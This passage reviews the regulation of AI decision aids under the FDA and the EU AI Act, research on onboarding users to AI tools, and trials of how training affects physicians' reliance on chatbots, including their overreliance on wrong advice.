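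The fourth condition concerns whether professionals can check a recommendation, but they may not check it even when they can. The Michigan heat maps gave clinicians a way to notice a biased model, but did not significantly improve their diagnoses. The maze experiments suggest that professionals are more likely to check when checking takes little effort, as it may when a drug suggestion appears beside the relevant laboratory result. A ten-page account of an algorithm's logic might meet the legal condition, but clinicians on a ward round would probably not read it.

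Software that does not qualify for the exemption may need FDA review, and its label must then give professionals the information they need to use it safely. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested a model card as one way to present that information for AI-enabled devices. A developer may therefore have to choose between explaining its software well enough for professionals to check it and submitting it to the FDA for review.

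### Instructions and oversight under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, usually its developer, from its deployer, the organisation or professional that uses it.

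Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. They must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, the measures used, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- uses, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and information about its input and training data
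- where applicable, information that helps deployers explain and interpret its output
- the arrangements for human oversight, maintenance and updates

The list resembles the 31 source attributes, but it more directly covers the conditions under which a system fails. The sample card for the brain-scan tool did not describe the bleeds that the tool missed. If the developer knew that the tool missed them because they were small, the instructions under Article 13 would have to include this.

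These instructions go to the deployer, which in a hospital is the institution. They could stay in the purchasing office, much as critics of the American labels feared. Two other articles are meant to get the information to people beyond that office.

Under Article 14, providers must design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that make recommendations to inform people's decisions.

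Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who spots a mistake, for example, needs the authority to overrule the software. Without enough support, an overseer might face 200 cases an hour and be unable to review any of them properly.

Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it, however. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, who presumably knew that software makes mistakes, often followed wrong suggestions. Articles 13 and 14 do not require a provider to show that people who have read the instructions catch more errors. A provider could measure this with RAIR and RSR, and a deployer could ask for the results before buying.

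The EU AI Act gives patients only limited rights to information. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a system that is high-risk because its purpose is on the Act's list makes or assists decisions about them, and Article 86 lets some of those people ask for an explanation of the system's role. Both articles cover emergency triage, but not a scan-reading tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient may have to ask whether AI helped to read the scan. Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but doesn't require them to say how often the chatbot gives wrong medical advice.

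### The 2026 amendment

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties apply to systems used for the listed purposes from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later. The European Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

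A hospital that buys a scan-reading tool in December 2026 therefore can't yet invoke Article 13 or insist on a design that meets Article 14. It will still receive instructions for use, because the EU's medical-device rules already require them. The delay may matter more to a company buying software to rank job applicants, because the medical-device rules don't cover such software.

The amendment also changed Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers far more than high-risk systems. The original wording, which had applied since February 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. They had to consider those people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people the system would be used on. A law firm whose staff drafted letters with a chatbot had this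 duty, as did a hospital.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing companies' duty to train their staff, set out in Article 4 of the EU AI Act, with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Employers could ignore that encouragement, unlike an obligation. They need to work from the amended Article 4, because the 2024 wording no longer settles what they owe their staff.

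General AI literacy also differs from the competence that Article 26 demands. A course on how chatbots invent facts might satisfy a literacy duty, whatever trials find about the effects of such courses, but it would not teach a triage nurse which patients' urgency a particular system tends to underrate. To oversee that system, the nurse needs the system's instructions and practice with cases it gets wrong.

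## Onboarding users to a particular system

Onboarding can give the nurse that practice. A course has room for only a few lessons, so its designers need to choose the ones that would prevent the most mistakes. A list of the system's errors isn't enough to identify those lessons, because nurses may already catch some of the errors and may also reject the system's advice about patients it assesses well.

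### The procedure in outline

A hospital could prepare a course for its lung-scan tool in five steps:

1. Collect past scans with known diagnoses. Have radiologists read them alone and then with the tool. Record their answers, the tool's answers, and when they followed the tool.
2. Find groups of scans on which people rely on the tool wrongly, such as scans from older machines on which they accept a false all-clear.
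3. Describe each group in words that a radiologist could apply to a new scan.
4. Have new users read examples from each group. After each one, tell them whether they and the tool were right, and what to do with similar scans.
5. Test these users on new scans, and compare them with people who did not take the course.

The hospital should use scans that the model was not trained on, or the tool will look more accurate than it is. It also needs many scans, because a group that makes up 5% of 300 scans has only 15, too few to show whether radiologists should ignore the tool for that group.

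*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntegrAI, an algorithm that automatically finds groups and writes their descriptions.

### Finding the cases where people rely wrongly

In their main experiment, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road showed a traffic light. The team first had 25 people judge photographs alone and then with an AI's help. A "Use AI Answer" button recorded when they relied on the AI. The team then trained models on the responses to these 400 photographs to predict how people would have responded to the thousands of others.

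IntegrAI then turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in a space where similar photographs lie close together. The team used embeddings from CLIP, a model that puts images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a motorway at night lies near the words "motorway at night". IntegrAI also adds the AI's answer for each photograph to its embedding, so a group can consist of, say, night-time photographs in which the AI found no traffic light.

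Each group, or "region", contains every point within a certain distance of a centre. A photograph with coordinates x belongs to the region if ‖w ∘ (x − c)‖ < γ, where c is the centre, γ is the radius, and w is a list of weights that make some coordinates count more than others. Each region comes with one instruction, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it.

The algorithm looks for the region with the largest gain. The gain is the number of mistakes people make there now, minus the number they would make if they followed the instruction. Suppose a region has 100 photographs, and the AI is right on 90 of them, while people alone would be right on 75. People currently use the AI's answer on 20 and decide alone on the other 80. If those 20 are typical, people make 20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.25 = 22 mistakes. Always using the AI would cut this to 10, a gain of 12.

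In another region, the AI might be right on only half of the photographs. If people already ignore it there, telling them to do so won't help, so onboarding may not need to cover an AI's worst failures.

A region must also stay within size limits, and most of its cases must call for the same action. In one test of the algorithm, each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the data, and at least 80% of its cases had to call for the same action. While searching, the algorithm replaces the region's sharp edge with a gradual one so that it can improve the boundary in small steps. It tries both instructions and keeps the better one. It then assumes people have learned that lesson and searches for the region with the largest remaining gain.

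The team tested IntegrAI on simulated people who followed the instructions perfectly. With ten regions, the simulated people were wrong on 17.8% of the traffic-light photographs, compared with about 19% when three other methods were used to find the regions. On three other datasets, at least one of those methods did about as well as IntegrAI.

### Putting each group into words

A radiologist can't use a set of coordinates, so a language model describes each region in words. It bases the descriptions on short texts about the photographs. These texts come from captions or from records of the weather, the time of day and the objects in view.

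The language model first receives 15 of these texts from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a summary that should let a person tell the two groups apart. The algorithm places this summary in the same space as the photographs and finds two counterexamples: the photograph outside the region that best matches the summary and the one inside that matches it worst. The language model receives these too and writes a new summary, and the process repeats.

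Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of empty motorways at night. The first summary mentioned the motorway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when they are present. The algorithm then found a busy city street at night that matched the summary but lay outside the region. Two rounds later, the summary described an uncongested motorway.

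The model seems to write more specific descriptions when it is also given texts from outside the region. For a set of pictures that all contained an apple, it wrote "fruit" when it was given only texts from inside the set, and "apple" when it was also given some from outside. Further rounds of counterexamples improved the descriptions only slightly.

The descriptions in the actual traffic-light course were much vaguer. One covered city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph of a road.

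### How the lesson runs

Participants first practised on a few clear photographs and read a "human-AI card", which is a model card that also includes human accuracy. In this case, people were 72% accurate and the AI was 78% accurate. The card also listed the AI's accuracy by type of photograph. For example, the AI was right on 86% of photographs with no traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four.

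Users can't apply these two figures directly, because they don't yet know whether a photograph contains any lights. When it does, the AI can be wrong only by answering that there are none, so it missed the lights in 38% of the photographs that had one to four. The card could have told users to look again whenever the AI found no light.

Participants then worked through one lesson for each region:

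1. They judged a photograph from the region, with the AI's answer in view.
2. They learned whether they and the AI were right.
3. They saw the description of the region, the instruction to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of people and of the AI, and a gallery of similar photographs.

At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

### Results for traffic lights and exam questions

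The team also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. Each group had about 50 people, who judged 20 photographs or answered 15 questions per condition. Everyone who used the AI read the human-AI card, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the lessons.

In some conditions, if a new case in the test fell into one of the regions, users also saw the region's description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

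| Condition | Traffic lights: right | Seconds per photograph | Exam questions: right | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| With AI and onboarding | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| With AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
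| With AI and a simpler course | 80.4% | 6.8 | not tested | – |

On the traffic-light task, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without onboarding. No other condition produced a statistically significant improvement. People who had onboarding pressed the "Use AI Answer" button on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for people who had none, and they worked faster.

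It is less clear which part of the course helped. The simpler course used regions from another algorithm and gave people examples and feedback but no descriptions. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that practice alone does not explain their result, because the simpler course did not produce a significant improvement. But the two courses' results differ by only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4, so the difference could easily be chance. Given how vague the descriptions were, practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

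Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions, although the regions were easier to recognise. These regions included questions about psychology, logical fallacies and calculation, and most people can tell when a question involves a calculation.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, so people often had no better answer of their own even when they knew the AI was weak. GPT-3.5's explanations also often showed that it was unsure, for example by pointing out that a question did not specify which president it meant. People could tell from this, without a lesson, when to think harder.

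GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. A stronger model would probably outperform the public by even more on such questions, so this kind of onboarding would add even less.

The recommendations did not help as the team had hoped. With recommendations added, people who had taken the traffic-light course used the AI's answer on 66.5% of photographs, but they were less accurate and slower than with the course alone. On the exam questions, accuracy was about five points lower with recommendations alone, and each question took six seconds longer. The paper calls the drop in accuracy weakly significant, and after correction for multiple tests it could be chance (p = 0.10). A recommendation for a whole region can be wrong for a particular case, and users who also have an explanation of that case must then decide which to believe.

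### Letting users find the pattern themselves

The team automated the descriptions because many people in an earlier experiment had failed to work them out. In that experiment, reported in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), online workers were given questions about short passages. They could answer each question themselves or let a simulated AI answer it, without seeing its answer first. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

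The training consisted of nine questions. After each, workers learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw two contrasting examples, one from the same topic area and one from just outside it, along with words typical of the area. Finally, they wrote their own rule about when to use the AI, and they could consult this rule during the test.

To choose the nine questions, the team assumed that people treat a new case like the most similar lesson they remember, and otherwise follow their old habits. The algorithm adds one example at a time, picking the one that would prevent the most mistakes. If people learn this way and do not apply a lesson too broadly, the chosen examples produce at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement that the best set of the same size would produce.

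Among real people, only 25 of the 50 trained workers wrote accurate rules about what the AI was good at. Others wrote rules that were unrelated to the topic or too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at those about musicians. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the right ones, and the rest scored 53.5. The workers with accurate rules may simply have been more careful.

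Overall, the trained group did no better than an untrained group (58.2 against 57.6). The comparison favored the untrained workers, who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Trained workers did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they gave to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Even workers with accurate rules often gave the AI questions on topics where it was always wrong.

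The contrasting examples seem to have helped people find the pattern. Another group of 50 took a course that highlighted the words behind the AI's answers but had no contrasting examples or list of typical words. Only 14 of them wrote accurate rules.

### Telling people where the AI fails

A simpler approach is to state each weakness in a sentence. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* reports a test of this with 225 online workers, who classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. The simulated AI got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only three of ten cases from two groups that the researchers had chosen as its weak spots. Some workers saw a sentence about the weakness beside each of those ten cases, for example that the model confuses two kinds of bird 80% of the time. The sentences appeared during the task, but a course could teach the same facts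 beforehand.

The results depended on what people could do with the warning. The AI often confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. Workers who saw only its answers accepted these mistakes and did worse on the woodpeckers than workers with no AI. Workers who also saw the warning avoided this drop in performance, because they could look at the bird and decide for themselves.

For hotel reviews, the warnings covered very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. These are easy to recognise, but accuracy on them did not improve. Without help, people could barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so a warning that the AI was probably wrong left them guessing. They could have chosen the opposite of its answer, which is right 80% of the time when the AI is right only 20% of the time. A warning that explained this might have worked better, though nobody tested one.

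The warnings also helped little with satellite images, because people were right about 90% of the time without the AI and noticed its mistakes on their own.

Workers who saw warnings did better overall on the reviews and the birds than those with no AI, but not significantly better than those who saw the AI's answers without warnings. With only 25 people in each group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The clearest benefit was on the woodpeckers.

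The warnings may also have affected ordinary cases, where the AI was usually right. Workers who saw them tended to follow the AI more on those cases. The paper suggests that an AI seems more reliable elsewhere when its errors are confined to known groups. This helps if the list of weaknesses is complete, but otherwise people may become less alert to unlisted failures.

### Teaching the task instead of the tool

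Some courses teach people what the model has learned about a task so that they can do the task better themselves. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) did this with fake hotel reviews. The model had learned, for example, that the word "Chicago" suggests a fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Participants read a list of such patterns or worked through ten reviews with the telling words highlighted.

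Training raised people's accuracy without help to about 60%, compared with 86% for the model. When people also had live help from the model, they reached just over 70%. Training helped them do about as well with highlighted words alone as with more direct help. Tutorials from a simple model worked better than those from a more accurate but more complex one.

This kind of course may suit people who will have to work without the model. It did much less to help participants rely on the model, since the trained participants would have scored about 15 points higher by always following it. The course explained the model's patterns but did not tell people which of the model's answers to reject.

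### Letting clinicians look up similar patients

The courses above chose the examples for the learner, but in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) let health professionals explore examples themselves. The study used the AI described earlier that assesses stroke patients' exercises. Ten therapists ranked three kinds of explanation for onboarding. They put similar cases slightly above explanations of what would have to change for the AI to reverse its verdict, and both above a list of the features that had mattered most to the verdict.

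The team built a map on which each point represents a recording of a patient, with similar recordings close together. For a new patient, the system picks out the five nearest recordings. A therapist can move the mouse over each one to see that patient's condition, how well the AI did, and how closely two therapists agreed. Knowing how closely they agreed helps in judging the AI's mistakes, because an error is less worrying on a case that therapists disagree about than on an obvious one.

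Sixteen health professionals assessed patients with and without the map. In both cases, they saw the AI's verdict and the features behind it. They made a higher proportion of right decisions and a lower proportion of wrong ones with the map. Few other onboarding experiments have studied professionals doing their own kind of work.

The experiment compared having the map with not having it, so it can't show whether exploring the map works better than reading a short summary of the AI's weak spots. The recordings came from only 15 patients, and even the closest match among them may not be very similar to a new patient.

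### Reading about an AI or practising with it

Hospitals often have to choose between giving staff a document and giving them time to practise. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared the two in a surveillance game. The 60 participants were university students and staff who played video games or had done so in the past. Each participant flew one aircraft while an AI flew another. Together they had four minutes to identify targets as neutral or hostile and to find out what weapons the hostile ones had. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within its range, and the AI's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's.

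Players could leave the AI to choose its own priorities, set its priorities for it, or steer it directly. The team divided them into three groups of 20:

- The documentation group read six pages, modelled on a model card, about how the AI planned its path and made decisions, and about its strengths and weaknesses.
- The practice group flew a training round with the AI.
- The control group learned only how to give it commands, and did their training round without it.

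All three groups then played four rounds.

| | Documentation | Practice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Right answers on a three-question quiz about the AI | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups played differently. Players who had read about the AI or practised with it were more likely than the control group to send it to identify weapons, which made use of its sturdier aircraft. The difference was largest in the first two rounds, and the control group later moved towards the same strategy. Both kinds of preparation therefore helped people adopt the strategy earlier, though they could also learn it by playing.

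The documentation group adopted the strategy fastest and followed it most fully. Many of its members left all the dangerous work to the AI and kept their own aircraft safe, which typically earned about 1,300 points. To score much higher, a team had to identify every weapon before time ran out, and the AI could not do this alone. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document made people too cautious to get the best scores.

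That caution had advantages, however, because many players who took the risk lost more points from damage than they gained by finishing early. The documentation group scored as well on average as the other groups and had the highest scores in the last round. Steady results may matter more than occasional excellent ones on a real mission or in a hospital.

The practice group was more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities, because many had tried this setting when nothing was at stake. Some players in the other two groups avoided it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment during a scored round. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration. They were good at predicting the AI's path, which they had watched, but worse at predicting how it chose its targets. Eight people in the documentation group said they needed a round or two to apply what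 they had read.

In interviews, 23 players said it helped to know how the AI made decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Some internal detail was useful here because it let players predict the AI's next move and change its orders. Most players found its exact formulas too complicated to use during the game.

Among the players who had read the document or practised, those with a background in AI did worse on the quiz than those without (1.45 against 2.11). The researchers suspect that they assumed this AI worked like others they knew. A course for experts may need to correct such assumptions.

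Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free exploration, though they did not test the combination. Their AI followed fixed rules, which makes it easier to describe, and easier for users to learn by watching it, than a system that behaves less regularly.

### When onboarding can work

Onboarding, like any account of an AI's weak spots, depends on the AI's mistakes following a pattern that someone can convey in words or through examples. A description such as "photographs with varying weather, traffic and signage" doesn't help users distinguish one group of cases from another, even if an algorithm has found the group's boundary accurately.

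Users must also be able to tell whether the description covers a case before they know the answer. They can see that a review is short, but not that a blurred photograph contains three traffic lights. Designers can test this with little effort by giving people the description and some new cases, and asking which ones it covers.

A pattern may not be worth teaching even if people can recognise it. They also need something better to do when the AI is weak, such as relying on their own judgement, asking a colleague or running another test, as the exam questions and hotel reviews show. The lesson is wasted if people already notice the mistakes, as they did with the satellite images. The advice to prostate pathologists about grade groups 1 and 2 looks promising by these standards, because pathologists know when they are hesitating between the two and can turn to a more accurate opinion.

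*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* explains that developers may not be able to fix a regular failure soon after finding it, because retraining a model to remove one failure can cause others, and the data needed may be expensive or hard to find. A lesson about the failure can protect users in the meantime.

None of these experiments used a current language model. An employer could follow the same five steps for one task, such as drafting replies to insurance claims, by collecting a few hundred claims and recording where staff wrongly accept or reject the model's drafts. But that would not prepare staff for the other tasks they bring to a chatbot.

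## Training people to use general-purpose chatbots

A lung-scan tool does one task, so a course can cover it. But a doctor may ask a chatbot to suggest a diagnosis, check a dose, summarise a letter and word an apology, and nobody can measure in advance how often it fails at each. Most teaching about chatbots is therefore AI-literacy training, the subject of Article 4 of the EU AI Act. Many doctors have now taken such courses, but few trials have tested whether this training helps.

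### What people infer from a few answers

People use the answers they have seen from a chatbot to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

People's beliefs about what a chatbot can do affect how accurate it is for them. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let h(x) be the share of a person's questions that are x. The model's accuracy for that person is the sum of h(x) × t(x) over all questions. Benchmark designers usually fix h in advance, but chatbot users choose their own questions, partly based on what they believe the model can do. A better model can therefore give people worse results if they ask it more of the questions it gets wrong.

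Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Its users soon learn this, ask it only about arithmetic, and get no wrong answers. Another model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users see it solve a hard problem and conclude that it can do any mathematics. If they divide their questions equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

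The team surveyed people to find out how they generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. Many of the inferences were reasonable, but some were not. For example, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question, which it got wrong.

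The team then trained a small language model on the judgements and used it to estimate what people would believe about eight chatbots after seeing a single answer. For users who rely on a chatbot whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, beliefs matched GPT-4's real abilities best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who want to be 99% sure, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, though the top score was only 0.392. The beliefs were also estimated, not collected from people who had used a chatbot for months. The study is better evidence that people generalise wrongly than that stronger models make the problem worse.

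GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are several generations behind current models, which could handle the football question easily. A course built on such examples would teach people to distrust a chatbot where it is now reliable. Teachers need to find out how the current version fails and check again after each update.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why lessons about language models' failure patterns, like the exam-question course described earlier, had not fully succeeded. They sorted the questions in two datasets by their existing labels and found groups on which a language model often failed, which suggests that there are patterns to teach. They conclude that such teaching could work if automatic methods got better at finding these groups and if researchers measured whether users learn to anticipate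 the errors.

Ordinary users also need the findings in a form they can apply. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, would mean to these users. It suggests that literacy courses could include plain reports of how a model is likely to behave.

### Doctors with a chatbot and no training

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal references and web searches, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group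 each physician was in.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

One possible reason is that the physicians did not know how to use the chatbot. They received no training in writing prompts, and nine of the 25 in the chatbot group had used a chatbot no more than once before. GPT-4's score of 92%, by contrast, came from a prompt the researchers had refined over several attempts. Goh and colleagues suggest that hospitals could train clinicians to write better prompts or supply ready-made ones.

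*Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not test this explanation or its rivals. Physicians may also have held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. A lesson on prompts would not fix that, so a course designer needs to know which explanation is right.

In the trial, among physicians who used chatbots more than once a month, those given GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it, but there was almost no difference among less frequent users. This is weak evidence because each group had so few physicians that chance could explain both results.

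The task may matter as much as the user. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial, run at about the same time and also with GPT-4, in which 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage patients. Such questions often have no single right answer. Physicians with the chatbot scored higher than those without it.

### Trained doctors in Lahore

Researchers in Lahore then ran trials with doctors who had taken a course. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 60 physicians from several Pakistani institutions were first trained in AI, including language models. Half could then use a language model alongside conventional resources, and the rest had only conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, the average diagnostic reasoning score was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted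 difference of 27.5 percentage points.

This benefit is far larger than the one Goh and colleagues found, but the training may not explain the difference. Physicians in both groups had taken the training, so the comparison shows only how much access helped trained physicians. Untrained physicians with the same access might have gained as much. The paper nonetheless concludes that its result underlines the need for AI education.

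Comparing the two trials doesn't settle the question either. Physicians without a chatbot scored about 74% in the US and 43% in Pakistan, so the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve. They also had 75 minutes instead of 60. The Lahore trial took place a year later, ending in May 2025, so its model is at least a year and a half old. Even after training, physicians who used the model scored 11.5 points below the model alone.

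*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports the other Lahore trial, which tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

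NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which the advice was sound. If the errors had no effect on those three, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases with planted errors, and their first-choice diagnosis was still right in about 62% of them. However, some physicians may not have read the advice.

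Doctors in the trial were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. No untrained physicians took part, so we don't know whether the course helped. Without it, doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. Every group used the chatbot, so we also don't know whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. And a chatbot in normal use may not be wrong in half of cases, so the 14-point loss is not a forecast of what a hospital would lose.

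In response to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a textbook, or heard it from a senior colleague, might have done as badly. The trial had no such comparison group, so it can't show that physicians place too much trust in machines in particular. The errors are just as dangerous for patients either way, but their cause could change what the course should teach. If any plausible diagnosis can mislead physicians, practice in checking a diagnosis against the evidence may help them more than lessons on how chatbots work.

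People who agree with a wrong AI suggestion would sometimes have made the same mistake without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it suggested diagnoses, which the doctors saw in only some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. The matches with hidden suggestions presumably occurred because some cases mislead both doctors and models. The 17-point difference might be due to overreliance, but it was not statistically significant.

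### What these trials compared

Other studies that mention training have a similar gap. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by it more than the remaining students did, so feeling influenced didn't indicate whether the chatbot had helped. Because every student attended the lecture, the study can't show whether more than 26 would have become less accurate without the lecture.

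*Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* (2025) varied the training. One group of doctors had five minutes' instruction on ChatGPT, then answered questions using ChatGPT with GPT-4. The other had five minutes' instruction on searching the medical literature, then used ordinary web searches. Any difference between the groups could come from the lesson or the chatbot.

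| Study | Who had been taught about the AI | What differed between the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Nobody | Access to the chatbot |
| Lahore trial of access | Everyone | Access to the chatbot |
| Qazi and colleagues | Everyone | Errors in the advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Everyone, for 30 minutes, on the interface | Whether doctors saw the suggestions |
| Hayden and colleagues | Everyone | Before and after using the chatbot |
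| Asthma trial | One group | Both the lesson and access to the chatbot |

None of these studies compared trained and untrained people using the same chatbot. To learn whether a course helps people reject bad advice, researchers would have to decide at random who takes it, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

### When researchers randomised the instruction

A few experiments have randomly chosen who received the instruction, though not among trained physicians. The best known is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write good prompts.

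Consultants did better with GPT-4 on tasks that suited it, but the team also designed a task to be beyond its abilities. Participants had to use interview comments and financial data to recommend a strategy to a company. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion. According to MIT Sloan, performance on this task was 13 percentage points lower with GPT-4 than without AI, and 24 points lower for people who had also seen the overview.

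Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". That explains why GPT-4 made people worse, but not why the overview was linked to a further drop. Perhaps learning to get polished answers made people more willing to believe them. Learning to write prompts doesn't teach people when to doubt the reply, but many courses for office workers teach mainly prompt writing.

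Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested tutorials meant to improve people's reliance on a conventional prediction model, not a chatbot. The experiment varied whether people got a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered the model they were about to use or machine learning in general. An interactive tutorial on the specific model reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task. No tutorial changed how much the weaker participants relied on the model. This fits the onboarding experiments, in which a warning helped only people who had a better answer to use instead.

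A general lesson about ChatGPT did worse. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru had high-school students solve math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Some students, chosen at random, first read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this overreliance, and it increased underreliance by making students ignore more of the right recommendations. A longer course with practice might do better than a single text.

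*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Regulating use includes deciding when to ask for help and whether to accept it. This is closer to good reliance than knowledge about AI is, but it does not necessarily mean that students catch more errors.

Knowledge about AI is easier to raise than the ability to recognise its influence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They scored significantly higher on items about data and the concepts behind AI, but not on items about recognising AI persuasion or its influence on them. An employer who judged the training by the overall score would consider it a success, but would not know whether staff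 were now more likely to resist a wrong answer.

The experiments are too few and too different to show what a good course looks like. They do give employers some reason to prefer hands-on practice to a general talk, with staff working on one real task, using the model they will use at work and seeing some of its wrong answers. The experiments also suggest that employers should check whether a course on writing prompts has made staff too ready to believe the chatbot.

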